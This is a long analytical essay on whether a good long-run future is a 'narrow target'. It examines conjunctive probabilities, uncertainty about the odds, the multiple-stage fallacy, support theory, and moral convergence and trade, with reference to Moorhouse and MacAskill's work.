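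A lack of money is also a likely common cause of most of the deprivations in the survey, since money buys food, fuel and a home with better services. The essay's argument is about societies that already have abundance and can still go wrong over population ethics or the treatment of digital minds. If every likely future were rich, differences in wealth would do little to make those issues go well or badly together.

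The choice of dimensions may also have affected the result. Alkire and Foster take the low correlations as a sign that their indicators suit a multidimensional analysis, which makes sense because two indicators that always agree would measure the same thing twice. A list of deprivations with more or less overlap would have given a different gap between the actual rate and the product. A list of ways for the future to go wrong has the same problem, and nobody has a sample of futures in which to measure the overlap.

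## When the odds themselves are uncertain

The calculations so far treat p as a known number, but nobody knows how likely a future is to clear the threshold for freedom or for the treatment of digital beings. If the same unknown p applies to every dimension, raising a best guess at p to the power n underestimates the chance of clearing every threshold.

Suppose p is either 0.8 or 1 on all ten dimensions, and we think the two equally likely. If p is 0.8, the chance of clearing all ten thresholds is 11%, and if p is 1, it is 100%. We should therefore give the average of these chances, 55%. Using the average value of p, 0.9, would give only 35%.

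### Why the best guess gives too low a figure

In general, the chance of clearing every threshold is E[pⁿ], where E stands for an average weighted by how likely we think each value of p is. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that

E[pⁿ] ≥ (E[p])ⁿ.

Using our best guess for p understates the chance of success in all n dimensions, because pⁿ rises more steeply as p increases. With ten dimensions, moving p from 0.9 up to 1 adds 65 percentage points to the chance, while moving it down to 0.8 removes only 24, so errors in the two directions don't cancel out. The understatement grows as we become less sure about p. With two dimensions, it equals the variance of p, because E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p).

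None of this requires a common cause in the world. Each success is evidence that the odds are high, as with the coin that a die roll selected.

### A uniform prior and a more hopeful one

A prior is a distribution of belief over the possible values of p. The simplest is uniform, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average of pⁿ is then the area under the curve pⁿ from 0 to 1:

E[pⁿ] = ∫ pⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

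With ten dimensions this is 1/11, or about 9%. The average p is 0.5, and a known p of 0.5 would give only 0.1%.

The chain rule gives the same answer and shows why it is so much higher. Under a uniform prior, a future that has cleared k thresholds has a chance of (k + 1)/(k + 2) of clearing the next, a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. The chance of clearing all n is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × n/(n + 1).

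When these chances are multiplied, each numerator cancels the previous denominator, leaving 1/(n + 1). A future has a 1/2 chance of clearing the first threshold, but one that has cleared nine has a 10/11 chance of clearing the tenth.

Someone more hopeful might use a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Beta(9,1) has the density 9p⁸, so it favours high values and has an average of 0.9. The average of pⁿ becomes

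∫ 9p⁸ × pⁿ dp = 9/(9 + n),

which is 47% with ten dimensions and 15% with fifty. A known p of 0.9 gives 35% and 0.5%. For long lists the chance now falls roughly as 1/n, so doubling the number of dimensions about halves it. When p is known, doubling the number squares the chance, which turns 0.5% into 0.003%.

Beliefs about p with the same average can lead to very different results:

| Belief about p (average 0.9) | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
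|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| Evenly spread from 0.85 to 0.95 | 36% | 1.4% | 0.06% |
| Evenly spread from 0.8 to 1 | 42% | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| Beta(9,1) | 47% | 15% | 8.3% |
| 90% likely to be 1, 10% likely to be 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last row is the highest possible figure for this average, since pⁿ can never exceed p.

### How much depends on odds close to 1

In the second row of the table, p is uncertain but can't exceed 0.95, and the chance still falls toward zero as the list grows, because only values of p close to 1 stay well above zero when raised to a high power. Under the uniform prior with ten dimensions, more than two-thirds of the 9% chance comes from values of p above 0.9, which make up a tenth of the prior. With fifty dimensions, almost all of it does. If we spread the prior evenly between 0 and 0.9 instead, the chance with fifty dimensions falls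 from 2% to 0.01%.

Two hypotheses are enough to show this. Suppose we give 20% credence to the view that a future clears each of 20 thresholds with probability 0.99, and 80% to the view that it clears each with probability 0.5. The chance of clearing all 20 is

0.2 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.8 × 0.5²⁰,

or about 16%. The average p is 0.598, and raising that to the power 20 gives about 1 in 29,000.

Nearly all of the 16% comes from the favourable hypothesis, since the other contributes less than one in a million. Changing the unfavourable odds from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Changing the favourable odds from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the total to 7%. To bring the chance below 1%, a defender of the narrow target would have to persuade us to lower our credence in the favourable hypothesis from 20% to about 1.2%, which requires more than showing that it is probably false.

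Evidence of past failure can greatly lower the chance of meeting every threshold. Suppose we start from the uniform prior, then learn that one society missed one threshold, and assume that future societies face the same odds. Bayes' rule turns the prior into Beta(1,2), so the chance of meeting all n thresholds becomes 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)). With ten dimensions, the chance drops from 9% to 1.5%, and a second observed failure takes it to 0.35%. Williams observes that nearly every earlier society had moral blind spots, so there are many such failures. How much they should count depends on whether a richer and better-informed civilisation would face the same odds, which is a large part of the disagreement.

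### A probably narrow target

In the two-hypothesis example, 82% of futures are good if the favourable hypothesis is true, and about one in a million are good if it isn't. The 16% is the overall chance of a good future given uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, not the share of good futures under either one. Someone with these beliefs should be 80% confident that good futures are extremely rare and still give humanity a 16% chance of getting one.

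Moorhouse and MacAskill define a narrow target using a "reasonable probability distribution" over default futures. If that distribution includes our uncertainty about p, we should compare their 1% mark with the average probability of meeting every threshold. Under a uniform prior, that average falls below 1% only with 100 or more thresholds, compared with seven for a known p of 0.5. Under Beta(9,1), it takes 892, compared with 44 for a known p of 0.9. Few people could defend a list of 892 separate thresholds, so someone with that prior can't show that the target is narrow just by listing more of them.

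### When each dimension has its own unknown odds

The results change if our uncertainty about each dimension is independent of our uncertainty about the others. Multiplying the averages is then correct. In the earlier case where p is 0.8 or 1, for example, a separate coin toss might settle p for each dimension. Success on freedom would then tell us nothing about happiness. Each dimension would have a 90% chance of success, and the chance of succeeding on all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, the same as if p were known to be 0.9.

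If ten dimensions share a single unknown p with a uniform prior, the chance of meeting all ten thresholds is 1/11, or 9%. If each dimension has its own independent p with that prior, the chance is 0.1%. Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. With two unrelated groups of five, each with its own p, the chance is 1/6 × 1/6, or 2.8%. With five groups of two, it is 0.4%.

Engineers who estimate accident risk face the same question. They use the term "state-of-knowledge correlation" when their uncertainty about several components has a common source, such as failure rates that were all estimated from the same data. Deng (2018) notes that plugging in average values gives approximately the right average risk when engineers ignore this correlation. Including it can change the result a great deal. Suppose two identical pumps share a failure probability that is equally likely to be 1%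 or 19%, for an average of 10%. Multiplying the averages gives a 1% chance that both fail, but the correct figure is 1.8%.

For thresholds, then, it matters why we are unsure about p. Doubts about how wise or well-motivated future societies will be apply to most dimensions at once, as do doubts about how strict the thresholds should be, since a stricter standard lowers the odds on every dimension. But doubts about whether simple digital minds can suffer may have little bearing on whether people will remain free.

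### The empty galaxy

The best-known example of what point estimates can hide comes from astronomy. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent absence of alien civilisations and the huge number of stars where they could have arisen. Scientists often estimate how many civilisations there should be with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox arises from treating these uncertain factors as if they were known.

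Sandberg and colleagues begin with a toy model in which the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star is the product of nine factors. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1, and these guesses multiply to one in a billion. At those odds, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of cases. In about a quarter of such draws, the factors multiply to less than 1 in 100 billion, which leaves less than one expected civilisation in the galaxy.

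An empty galaxy is a conjunctive outcome, because all 100 billion stars have to lack a civilisation. Each star corresponds to a dimension in the narrow-target argument, and p is the chance that a given star has no civilisation. All the stars share the same unknown p, so the probability of an empty galaxy is the average of pⁿ over the possible values of p, where n is 100 billion. Raising the average p to the power n instead gives an absurdly small number.

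The parallel does not extend to the nine factors, even though they look more like a list of dimensions. In the toy model the uncertainties about the factors are independent, so the average of their product is still one in a billion and the expected number of civilisations is still 100. Only the chance of finding none changes. Humanity has one future, so its chance of clearing every threshold corresponds to the chance of a civilisation at a single star, which independent uncertainties do not change. Citing the Fermi result against the narrow-target argument requires a reason to think that the dimensions share the same uncertain odds, as stars do because the same physics and chemistry govern them all.

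In their full analysis, Sandberg and colleagues replaced the toy ranges with their own judgements about the seven factors of the Drake equation. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe, before accounting for the fact that nobody has seen any aliens. These chances come mostly from one factor, the origin of life, where they take the uncertainty to span at least 200 orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy was 41%.

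They spread most of the other factors evenly over orders of magnitude, and doing the same for thresholds has a large effect. Suppose every dimension has the same unknown risk of failure, which is equally likely to lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and so on up to certainty. The average chance p of clearing a single threshold is then about 0.89, and the chance of clearing all fifty is 51%, compared with 0.3% if p were known to be 0.89. But this prior gives a 50% chance that the risk is below 1%, which is a strong assumption about how people will treat digital beings or divide up the galaxies.

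In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates applied the method to the chance of a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI, which he modelled as six steps that must all happen. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, repeatedly picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, and multiplied the answers. His headline estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which describes a typical result. The probability of a single event is the ordinary average of the results, which was about 9.6%. In the example with 20 thresholds, the geometric mean of the odds would be about 1 in 49,000, although the probability is 16%.

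Picking each step's answer from a different person also loses any general optimism or pessimism that runs through one person's answers. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own answers together, the average rose to about 17%. Missing answers may explain some of the gap, but shared uncertainty would also produce a rise, because people who gave a high chance to one step tended to give high chances to others.

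### Uncertainty about what is valuable

The same averaging works for moral uncertainty, at least when estimating the chance of a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think easygoing moral views are unlikely to be right but don't rule them out. If someone gives 10% credence to a view on which 60% of default futures are mostly-great, and the rest to views on which almost none are, the overall chance is still about 6%.

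Averaging the value of a future is harder, because it requires a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by splitting their credence evenly between their three versions of utilitarianism. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of a best feasible future on one version and 0.8 on the other two, so its average value is about 0.53. This assumes that the gap between extinction and a best feasible future matters equally on all three views. They reject that assumption because it makes a view's weight depend on the size of the universe. When astronomers discovered around the 1920s that the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought, views without an upper limit on value would have lost nearly all their weight. The methods they find more plausible give more weight to these unbounded views, on which common-sense utopia falls furthest short.

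They also use uncertainty to argue directly for the narrow target. A distribution is fat-tailed if extreme values are fairly common, and they argue that the value of different uses of resources is probably distributed this way, with a few uses far better than the rest. Even if we only suspect this, they add, the distribution we get by averaging across our hypotheses is fat-tailed, because the hypothesis with the most extreme values determines the shape of its far end.

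Whether this makes the target narrow depends on what we average. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every use of resources is worth 1, and a 50% chance that one use in a thousand is worth 100 and the rest are worth 1. In the averaged distribution, the best uses are worth 100 and 0.05% of uses reach half of that. But if we compare uses with the best available under each hypothesis, all of them reach half of the best under the first and 0.1% do under the second, for an average of about 50%. A civilisation in the first situation has missed nothing, since no better use was possible. The averaged distribution is still useful for setting priorities, because the best use is worth 50.5 in expectation and a typical one is worth 1.

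## How many dimensions there are

Two people can agree about every possible future and still write lists of different lengths. Suppose one of them sets a single threshold for the treatment of digital beings, which 80% of futures clear. The other splits it in two, so that digital beings must have good lives and nobody may own them. If the two parts together demand exactly what the single threshold did, the same 80% of futures clear both, and the chain rule gives

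P(good lives) × P(no ownership given good lives) = 0.8.

The two probabilities must multiply to 0.8, so they could be 0.9 and about 0.89, or 0.8 and 1, but they can't both be 0.8. Someone who splits the dimension and assigns 0.8 to each part gets 0.64, although nothing about the futures has changed.

### Splitting, merging and adding

Splitting dimensions without adjusting their probabilities causes a large error over a whole list. Ten independent dimensions, each with a probability of 0.8, give an 11% chance of clearing them all. If someone splits each one in two and keeps 0.8 throughout, the chance falls to 1.2%. If the halves are independent and equally likely, each should have a probability of √0.8, or about 0.894, which brings the chance back to 11%. In general, splitting a dimension with probability p into m such parts requires a probability of p^(1/m) for each. Merging dimensions can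 cause the opposite error. If freedom and happiness are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, the single dimension "free and happy" has a probability of 0.64, and giving it 0.8 makes the future look safer than it is.

The same problem affects the uniform scores in the toy model. Splitting one uniform factor into two uniform factors halves the average value. The split leaves the futures unchanged only if the product of the two new factors is uniform. If the new factors are independent and have the same distribution, each must average about 0.71, and half of all futures must score above 0.8 on it. A uniform distribution could therefore be right for five broad issues or for the ten narrower ones they contain, but not for both.

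Adding a requirement to the list lowers the chance of a good future only if some futures that meet all the other requirements would fail the new one. The new requirement multiplies that chance by the probability of meeting it, given that the others are met. Adding "nobody is a slave" to a list that already has a demanding threshold for freedom leaves the chance unchanged, because any future that meets that threshold has no slaves. Adding acausal trade could lower it, because a society might be free, happy and fair to digital beings and still get acausal trade wrong.

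The issues in Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay can be counted in different ways. The list in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* has thirteen issues, with one entry for population ethics and one for digital beings. In the full essay, they describe about three ways to go wrong on population ethics (a civilisation that is too small, the wrong balance between numbers and average wellbeing, and lives of the wrong length) and about five on digital beings. Counting these separately brings the total to nineteen. With a 90% chance of getting each item right, the chance of getting them all right is 25% for thirteen items and 14% for nineteen.

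### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, warns that a long enough list of required stages can make almost anything look improbable. His example is an August 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded FiveThirtyEight, that gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver reasoned that Trump would have to survive six stages: the early free-for-all, closer scrutiny, the first contests in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame in which party leaders might try to stop him. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

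When Yudkowsky wrote his criticism, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, while Silver's odds implied 25%.

Yudkowsky mainly objects that the odds on a later stage should assume success at all the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. Forecasters may know this and still adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it. They also overlook alternative routes, so they may treat a stage as necessary when it isn't (though Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case). Finally, people tend to give moderate odds to whatever they are asked about, and multiplying enough moderate odds together gives a probability close to zero, so a motivated sceptic will be tempted to lower the estimate by listing more stages.

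People who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to set each probability too low. To get 74% for Trump's last two stages, a forecaster has to give them probabilities of about 90% and 80%, which sound rash to anyone who has heard how often 90% predictions fail. With fifty dimensions, lowering each probability from a true 99% to a modest-sounding 95% cuts the overall chance from 61% to 8%.

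In a May 2016 review, quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that his forecast of 2% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Six equally likely stages give 10% if each has a probability of 68%, and 15% if each has a probability of 73%. Giving each stage 50% instead of about 70% was enough to make the answer six to ten times too low.

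Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, by the statistician Peter Bruce, adds that the choice of six stages was arbitrary. With a 50% chance of passing each stage, Trump would have had a 6% chance overall with four stages and 0.8% with seven.

*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) shows that the forecast for Trump was flawed without relying on the election result. Each of the seventeen candidates had to gain attention, withstand scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates, so the same method would give each of them about a 2% chance. Those chances add up to roughly a third, yet one of the seventeen was almost certain to win. If all had been equally strong, each would have had a 6% chance, and Trump was leading in the polls.

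The narrow-target argument has no such check. The probabilities of all possible futures must add up to 1, but nothing requires any of those futures to be good. So an estimate could be far too low, for the same reason Silver's was, without anyone noticing.

### In defence of breaking things down

Events with a 2% chance do happen, so Trump's victory does not prove that Silver's figure was wrong. It is still evidence. Suppose someone thought at the time that 1.6% was the right figure with a probability of 80%, and that 15% was right with a probability of 20%. After Trump's victory, Bayes' rule reduces their confidence in the lower figure from 80% to about 29%. Yudkowsky's criticism also doesn't depend on the final outcome, because the gap between 25% and 74% was already visible with two stages to go. (The markets knew how Trump had passed the first four stages as well as that he had, which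 may explain part of the gap.)

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his odds had been conditional from the start. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had also tried to account for what success at earlier stages would imply. He thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap and powerful computers.

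He accepted that such imagining is hard and that this difficulty is a reason to take these estimates less seriously. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post thought that Kaufman could not have imagined these cases well enough. Kaufman's model gave only about a 3% chance that he would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also reduce most of the later risks. The model had about thirty probabilities, and adjusting each one for every such explanation would be daunting.

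Kaufman's broader defence is that breaking an event into steps usually works better than guessing. Businesses use this method to estimate a conversion funnel, the steps from first hearing about a product to buying it, and he says the results are much better than estimates made in one go. A commenter on Kaufman's Facebook post who had made predictions for the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

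These successes do not carry over easily to the long-run future. A business can measure the conditional odds directly by counting how many people reach each step and how many of them go on to the next. Forecasters in a tournament find out how their questions resolved and can learn from their mistakes. Nobody has seen a future that cleared nine thresholds and then reached the tenth, so we can't measure those odds or correct our estimates in the same way.

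Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid the crudest version of the fallacy because they don't forecast by multiplying the odds of each item on their list. But their toy model has the feature that worries Yudkowsky most: each factor's average score is 0.5 however many factors there are, and success on some doesn't affect the rest. This criticism doesn't apply to their argument about moral views that are fussy about resources, because that argument doesn't depend on a list. It also doesn't apply to the argument from one very hard threshold or to Yudkowsky's own claim that losing a single essential value could ruin a future.

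### Detail changes the judgement

Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Their experiments confirmed that people judge a hypothesis more likely when it is unpacked into its parts, and less likely when the alternative is unpacked.

In one such experiment, people estimated that natural causes account for 58% of deaths in the United States. Others judged the components separately and gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attacks and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. People might take the mention of a particular cause as a hint that it is common, so Tversky and Koehler also ran a test that ruled out such hints. Each person estimated the percentage of couples who have a certain number of children, and that number was the last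 digit of the person's own phone number. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

A list of moral errors breaks the alternative to a good future into specific cases. If support theory applies, people who have just read about discount rates, banned goods and simulations will give a good future a lower probability than people asked only whether the future will go well, even if the list taught them nothing new. An equally detailed list of ways to succeed should raise their estimates. Splitting one dimension into two and giving each the original 20% chance of failure is an extreme case of the same effect, because it raises the overall chance of failure to 36% if the two are independent.

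The effect isn't universal. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that the probabilities people gave to the parts sometimes added up to too little and sometimes to too much. Unpacking can also improve a judgement by reminding people of things they had forgotten. About nine in ten deaths in the United States have natural causes, so the people who judged the components separately came closer to the truth. We can therefore conclude from the experiments that a long list will probably make readers more pessimistic, but not whether they were too optimistic before.

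In the marble and spinner experiments, people mostly judged a combination as a whole and overestimated its probability. Someone who writes out every stage and multiplies the odds avoids that error, but can underestimate the probability by starting from odds that are too low.

### Lists that are too short

Moorhouse and MacAskill call their list "very far from exhaustive". Philosophers thought of acausal trade only recently, and the worst errors may come from even stranger issues that hardly anyone recognises today.

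They suggest a psychological reason why people underestimate how much has to go right. On the hedonic treadmill, someone thinks life would be almost as good as possible if they had some one thing, then gets it and finds that other things are missing. A society that reached what now looks like a near-best future might get used to it in the same way and see how much better it could still be. People would then keep finding new dimensions as they did well enough on the old ones.

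This supports a longer list only if the later judgement is more accurate. If people become dissatisfied because they have stopped noticing what they have, the additional demands reflect their habits, not how good their society is. Moorhouse and MacAskill also see a limit to the comparison, because people in a future that had lost most of its potential value might never feel that anything was missing, particularly if they could engineer their own and their children's preferences to be content with mediocre circumstances.

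One way to allow for the unknown is to add a dimension for "everything else". If ten known dimensions have odds of 0.9 each and everything else has odds of 0.5, the chance of clearing them all falls from 35% to 17%. But the 0.5 is a guess about issues that nobody has described, and it lowers the result more than any six of the known dimensions combined. The first version of Kaufman's cryonics model, for example, had so many categories for other problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He later reduced them after discussions with readers made him more confident that his list was complete.

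Whether an undiscovered dimension makes good futures rarer also depends on the standard. If every future misses the dimension's threshold, none meets the conjunctive standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale measures futures against the best feasible one, so a shortfall that all futures share makes no difference. If every future scores 0.3 on some unknown factor, the best feasible future does too, and the 0.3 cancels out. Similarly, if fewer than one future in ten thousand would get acausal trade right, the benchmark future, at the 99.99th percentile, probably gets it wrong too. An unknown issue narrows their target most when enough futures handle it well to set the benchmark but most handle it badly.

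### Is a very fragile future worth working on?

The number of factors also affects what people should do about the future. If value is the product of many factors, the future will probably achieve very little of its potential, so there seems to be much to gain by improving it. The researcher Carl Shulman questioned this inference in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* on 10 August 2025.

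Shulman argued that if there are very many factors, people will still get a lot of them wrong after any intervention, and the result will still be an extreme failure. Multiplying the value of such a future by ten might be easier, but going from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum achieves almost nothing. Far more is at stake in worlds where value is not fragile, for instance because better reasoning, better bargaining and greater wealth lead people to get things right systematically. He therefore thought there was more to gain by preventing disasters that would disrupt an otherwise likely success, such as a permanent human or AI dictatorship with bizarre aims or a very bad starting point.

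By his figures, the tenfold improvement adds about a billionth of the optimum. In a world headed for the optimum, reducing the risk of losing it by one in a billion would add as much.

MacAskill replied the next day that Shulman's conclusion depends on the number of factors. He agreed with it for 100 factors but thought it might not follow for 5. He suggested that the best opportunities may lie where value is a product of relatively few factors. People could also focus on worlds where society already has all but one of the factors right, or try to improve all the factors together.

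The table shows how much these options achieve if every score starts at 0.5 and value is a share of a perfect score.

| Factors | Value at the start | Gain from raising one score to 1 | Gain from raising every score to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 points | 40 points |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5 points | 60 points |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.1 points | 56 points |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.0001 points | 12 points |
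| 100 | about 10⁻²⁸% | about 10⁻²⁸ points | 0.003 points |

Raising one score from 0.5 to 1 doubles the value however many factors there are, but the absolute gain halves with each extra factor, from about 3 percentage points with five factors to almost nothing with 100. Fixing a single factor chosen in advance therefore does the most good when the list is shortest, which doesn't fit MacAskill's suggestion. His suggestion does fit the case where every factor improves, since the gain from raising every score from 0.5 to 0.9 is largest with three factors. Fewer factors leave less room for improvement, and more factors leave too many shortfalls.

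Working on the last remaining failure helps too, if people can tell which one it is. Suppose each of five factors independently succeeds (1) or fails (0), with equal chances. Choosing one factor in advance and guaranteeing it raises the chance of complete success from 3.1% to 6.3%. Waiting to see the results, and then repairing the failure if there is only one, raises it to 18.8%. With 100 factors, though, exactly one failure is too rare for this to matter, unless the factors are strongly correlated.

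MacAskill agreed with part of Shulman's point about worlds where value is not fragile. He thinks the argument succeeds if good futures are likely because future people will work out what is best and pursue it, but fails if they are likely because the correct moral view is easy to satisfy. In the second case, the argument would have to assume that the stakes are equal on every moral theory, which he and Moorhouse reject.

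For the first case, he quoted a calculation from *Convergence and Compromise*. Suppose people with different values never come to agree, and someone with a billionth of all power increases their share a hundredfold. By their standards, that might raise the value of the future to a millionth of what it would be if they had all the power. Now suppose instead that people tend to converge on the right values, humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best on average. Raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand would then achieve about as much, as would raising the average value by slightly more than one in a million. He thinks a person who devoted their life to either could do better than that.

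MacAskill had argued that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future. On 12 August, Moorhouse suggested that in practice this could mean preventing the kind of disruption Shulman had described. A permanent dictatorship could spoil many factors at once. If people would otherwise get most things right, preventing it protects all of those factors together, so the number of factors hardly matters.

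The figures of 5 and 100 also depend on how people draw up the list. Five factors at 0.5 have the same product as 100 factors at about 0.966, so both lists could describe a future that achieves 3.1% of its potential. Fixing one of the five would add 3.1 percentage points, while fixing one of the hundred would add 0.11, because each of the hundred covers a much smaller part of what can go wrong. Shulman's pessimism applies when a future has a hundred serious shortfalls, and a list with a hundred entries does not show that it does.

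## When people aim at the target and correct mistakes

The odds in "No Easy Eutopia" assume that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about whatever is best. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers what changes if people do. Its examples of rare designs that became common are aircraft and wings, which came about in different ways. Engineers set out to build a machine that flies, and they change designs that fail. Natural selection has no goal, but animals with slightly better wings leave more offspring, so small improvements add up over generations.

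A civilisation could reach a narrow target because people agree on where it is, or because they keep fixing what is wrong with their society. Moorhouse and MacAskill write mostly about agreement. They compare a mostly-great future to a small, distant island. Widespread moral agreement is like a ship's crew navigating well enough to reach it. A minority with the right values making deals with everyone else is like the ship sending out smaller boats, so that not everyone on board has to find the island.

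### Agreement on what is best

For agreement to be enough, most people with power would have to arrive at the right moral view and want to act on it. They would also have to want what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who fights poverty because she thinks it best has this motive only if she would switch on learning that something else was better. If most powerful people did have it, their agreement would be a common cause of success on nearly every dimension. Even a global dictator might then bring about a mostly-great future, as a surprising number of the essay's draft readers believed.

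Moorhouse and MacAskill think such agreement is unlikely. People today widely agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any goal. That agreement may break down once people can design lives in detail and rival theories of wellbeing call for different lives.

Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the Church's president reported a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Past moral progress is weak evidence too, because people raised with modern values will naturally think that history improved as it moved towards those values.

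Superintelligent AI advisers (far more capable than any human) could settle factual disputes and point out errors in reasoning. But politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook. Future people may do the same, and they may also reject their advisers' conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare presenting such conclusions to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

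A more hopeful argument is that people's selfish wants are mostly easy to satisfy, so very rich people with even a weak wish to do good should end up spending most of their money on it. Billionaires don't yet behave like this. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

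Forethought's main argument against expecting people to agree on values is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, the truth may strike most people as alien, and they may not want to learn or act on it. If there are no such facts, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to end up with exactly the same values. Two people who both become classical utilitarians might still disagree about what pleasure is, or which kinds of mind produce the most of it from a given amount of energy.

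If there are no moral facts, the case for pessimism depends on the target being narrow. If rough agreement about happiness and freedom were enough for a mostly-great future, disagreement about the ideal mind would do little harm. Anyone who rejects the earlier arguments for a narrow target therefore also has less reason to be pessimistic about agreement.

### Deals between people who disagree

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about partial agreement combined with trade. In this scenario, only a minority finds the right moral view and acts on it, but that minority holds at least a millionth of all power. If most people are satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and a small group of total utilitarians wants the other galaxies, both can get nearly everything they care about. The minority could also pay others to treat digital beings well, which might cost very little.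 AI could help by finding such deals and making contracts impossible to break.

One use of resources can sometimes satisfy two groups. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create a society that is both blissful and wise, and that society would meet thresholds that either group alone might have missed.

This works less well for groups that always want more resources and have a very specific use for them, because every galaxy one group gets is lost to the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in N has the right altruistic values, these people would make up about 10 in N of everyone with unlimited wants, or about 1% if N is a thousand. If the group received only a proportional share, and other people's projects were worth almost nothing by its standards, the future would achieve about 1% of its potential on the correct view.

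Deals also make threats possible. In the essay's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he gives in, he has less to spend on what he values, and if he refuses and she goes ahead, the animals suffer, so either way he would think the world better if Alice had never been in it.

Even a few threats could do great damage if bad things count for much more than good ones. At the top of MacAskill's tentative range, suffering has ten times the weight of happiness. If people use 5% of all resources to carry out threats and put the rest to the best possible use, the future is worth 0.95 − 10 × 0.05, or 0.45, and is no longer mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats closely. Few researchers publish on the subject, partly because discussing it could make threats more common.

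Concentrated power is a further danger, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right values, and a lone ruler with the wrong values has nobody to trade with. This counts against the idea that a single decision-maker could raise the expected value of the future by making success on different dimensions more correlated.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think self-interest is too weakly linked to overall value to lead a civilisation to a great future by accident. Good results might come about without anyone aiming at them, as when wings evolved although no animal was trying to evolve them, or when Adam Smith's butcher and baker made their customers better off by pursuing their own interests. But self-interested people have little reason to create more happy lives if those lives don't benefit them, and some reason to create digital servants whose lives are poor.

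### The arithmetic of trying again

Engineers rarely get an aircraft right at the first attempt, and the chance pⁿ assumes that a civilisation gets only one. Suppose instead that people can retry any dimension on which they have failed, up to T tries in all, and that they keep every success. A dimension then fails for good only if all T independent tries fail, which has probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The chance of clearing every threshold is

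P(all) = (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)ⁿ.

With a 50% chance of success on each try, this gives:

| Tries per dimension (T) | 20 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 2 | 0.3% | about 1 in 3 trillion |
| 3 | 7% | about 1.6 in a million |
| 5 | 53% | 4% |
| 10 | 98% | 91% |

Retries greatly weaken the effect of a long list. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the chance of success if people get only one try at each. But if they can retry, and each try has a 50% chance of working, one extra try per dimension makes up for the doubling. Forty dimensions with six tries each have the same 53% chance as twenty with five. Even a million dimensions would need only 21 tries each for a better-than-even chance. People need more tries when each is less likely to work. At 10% per try, twenty dimensions need 33 tries each to reach 53%.

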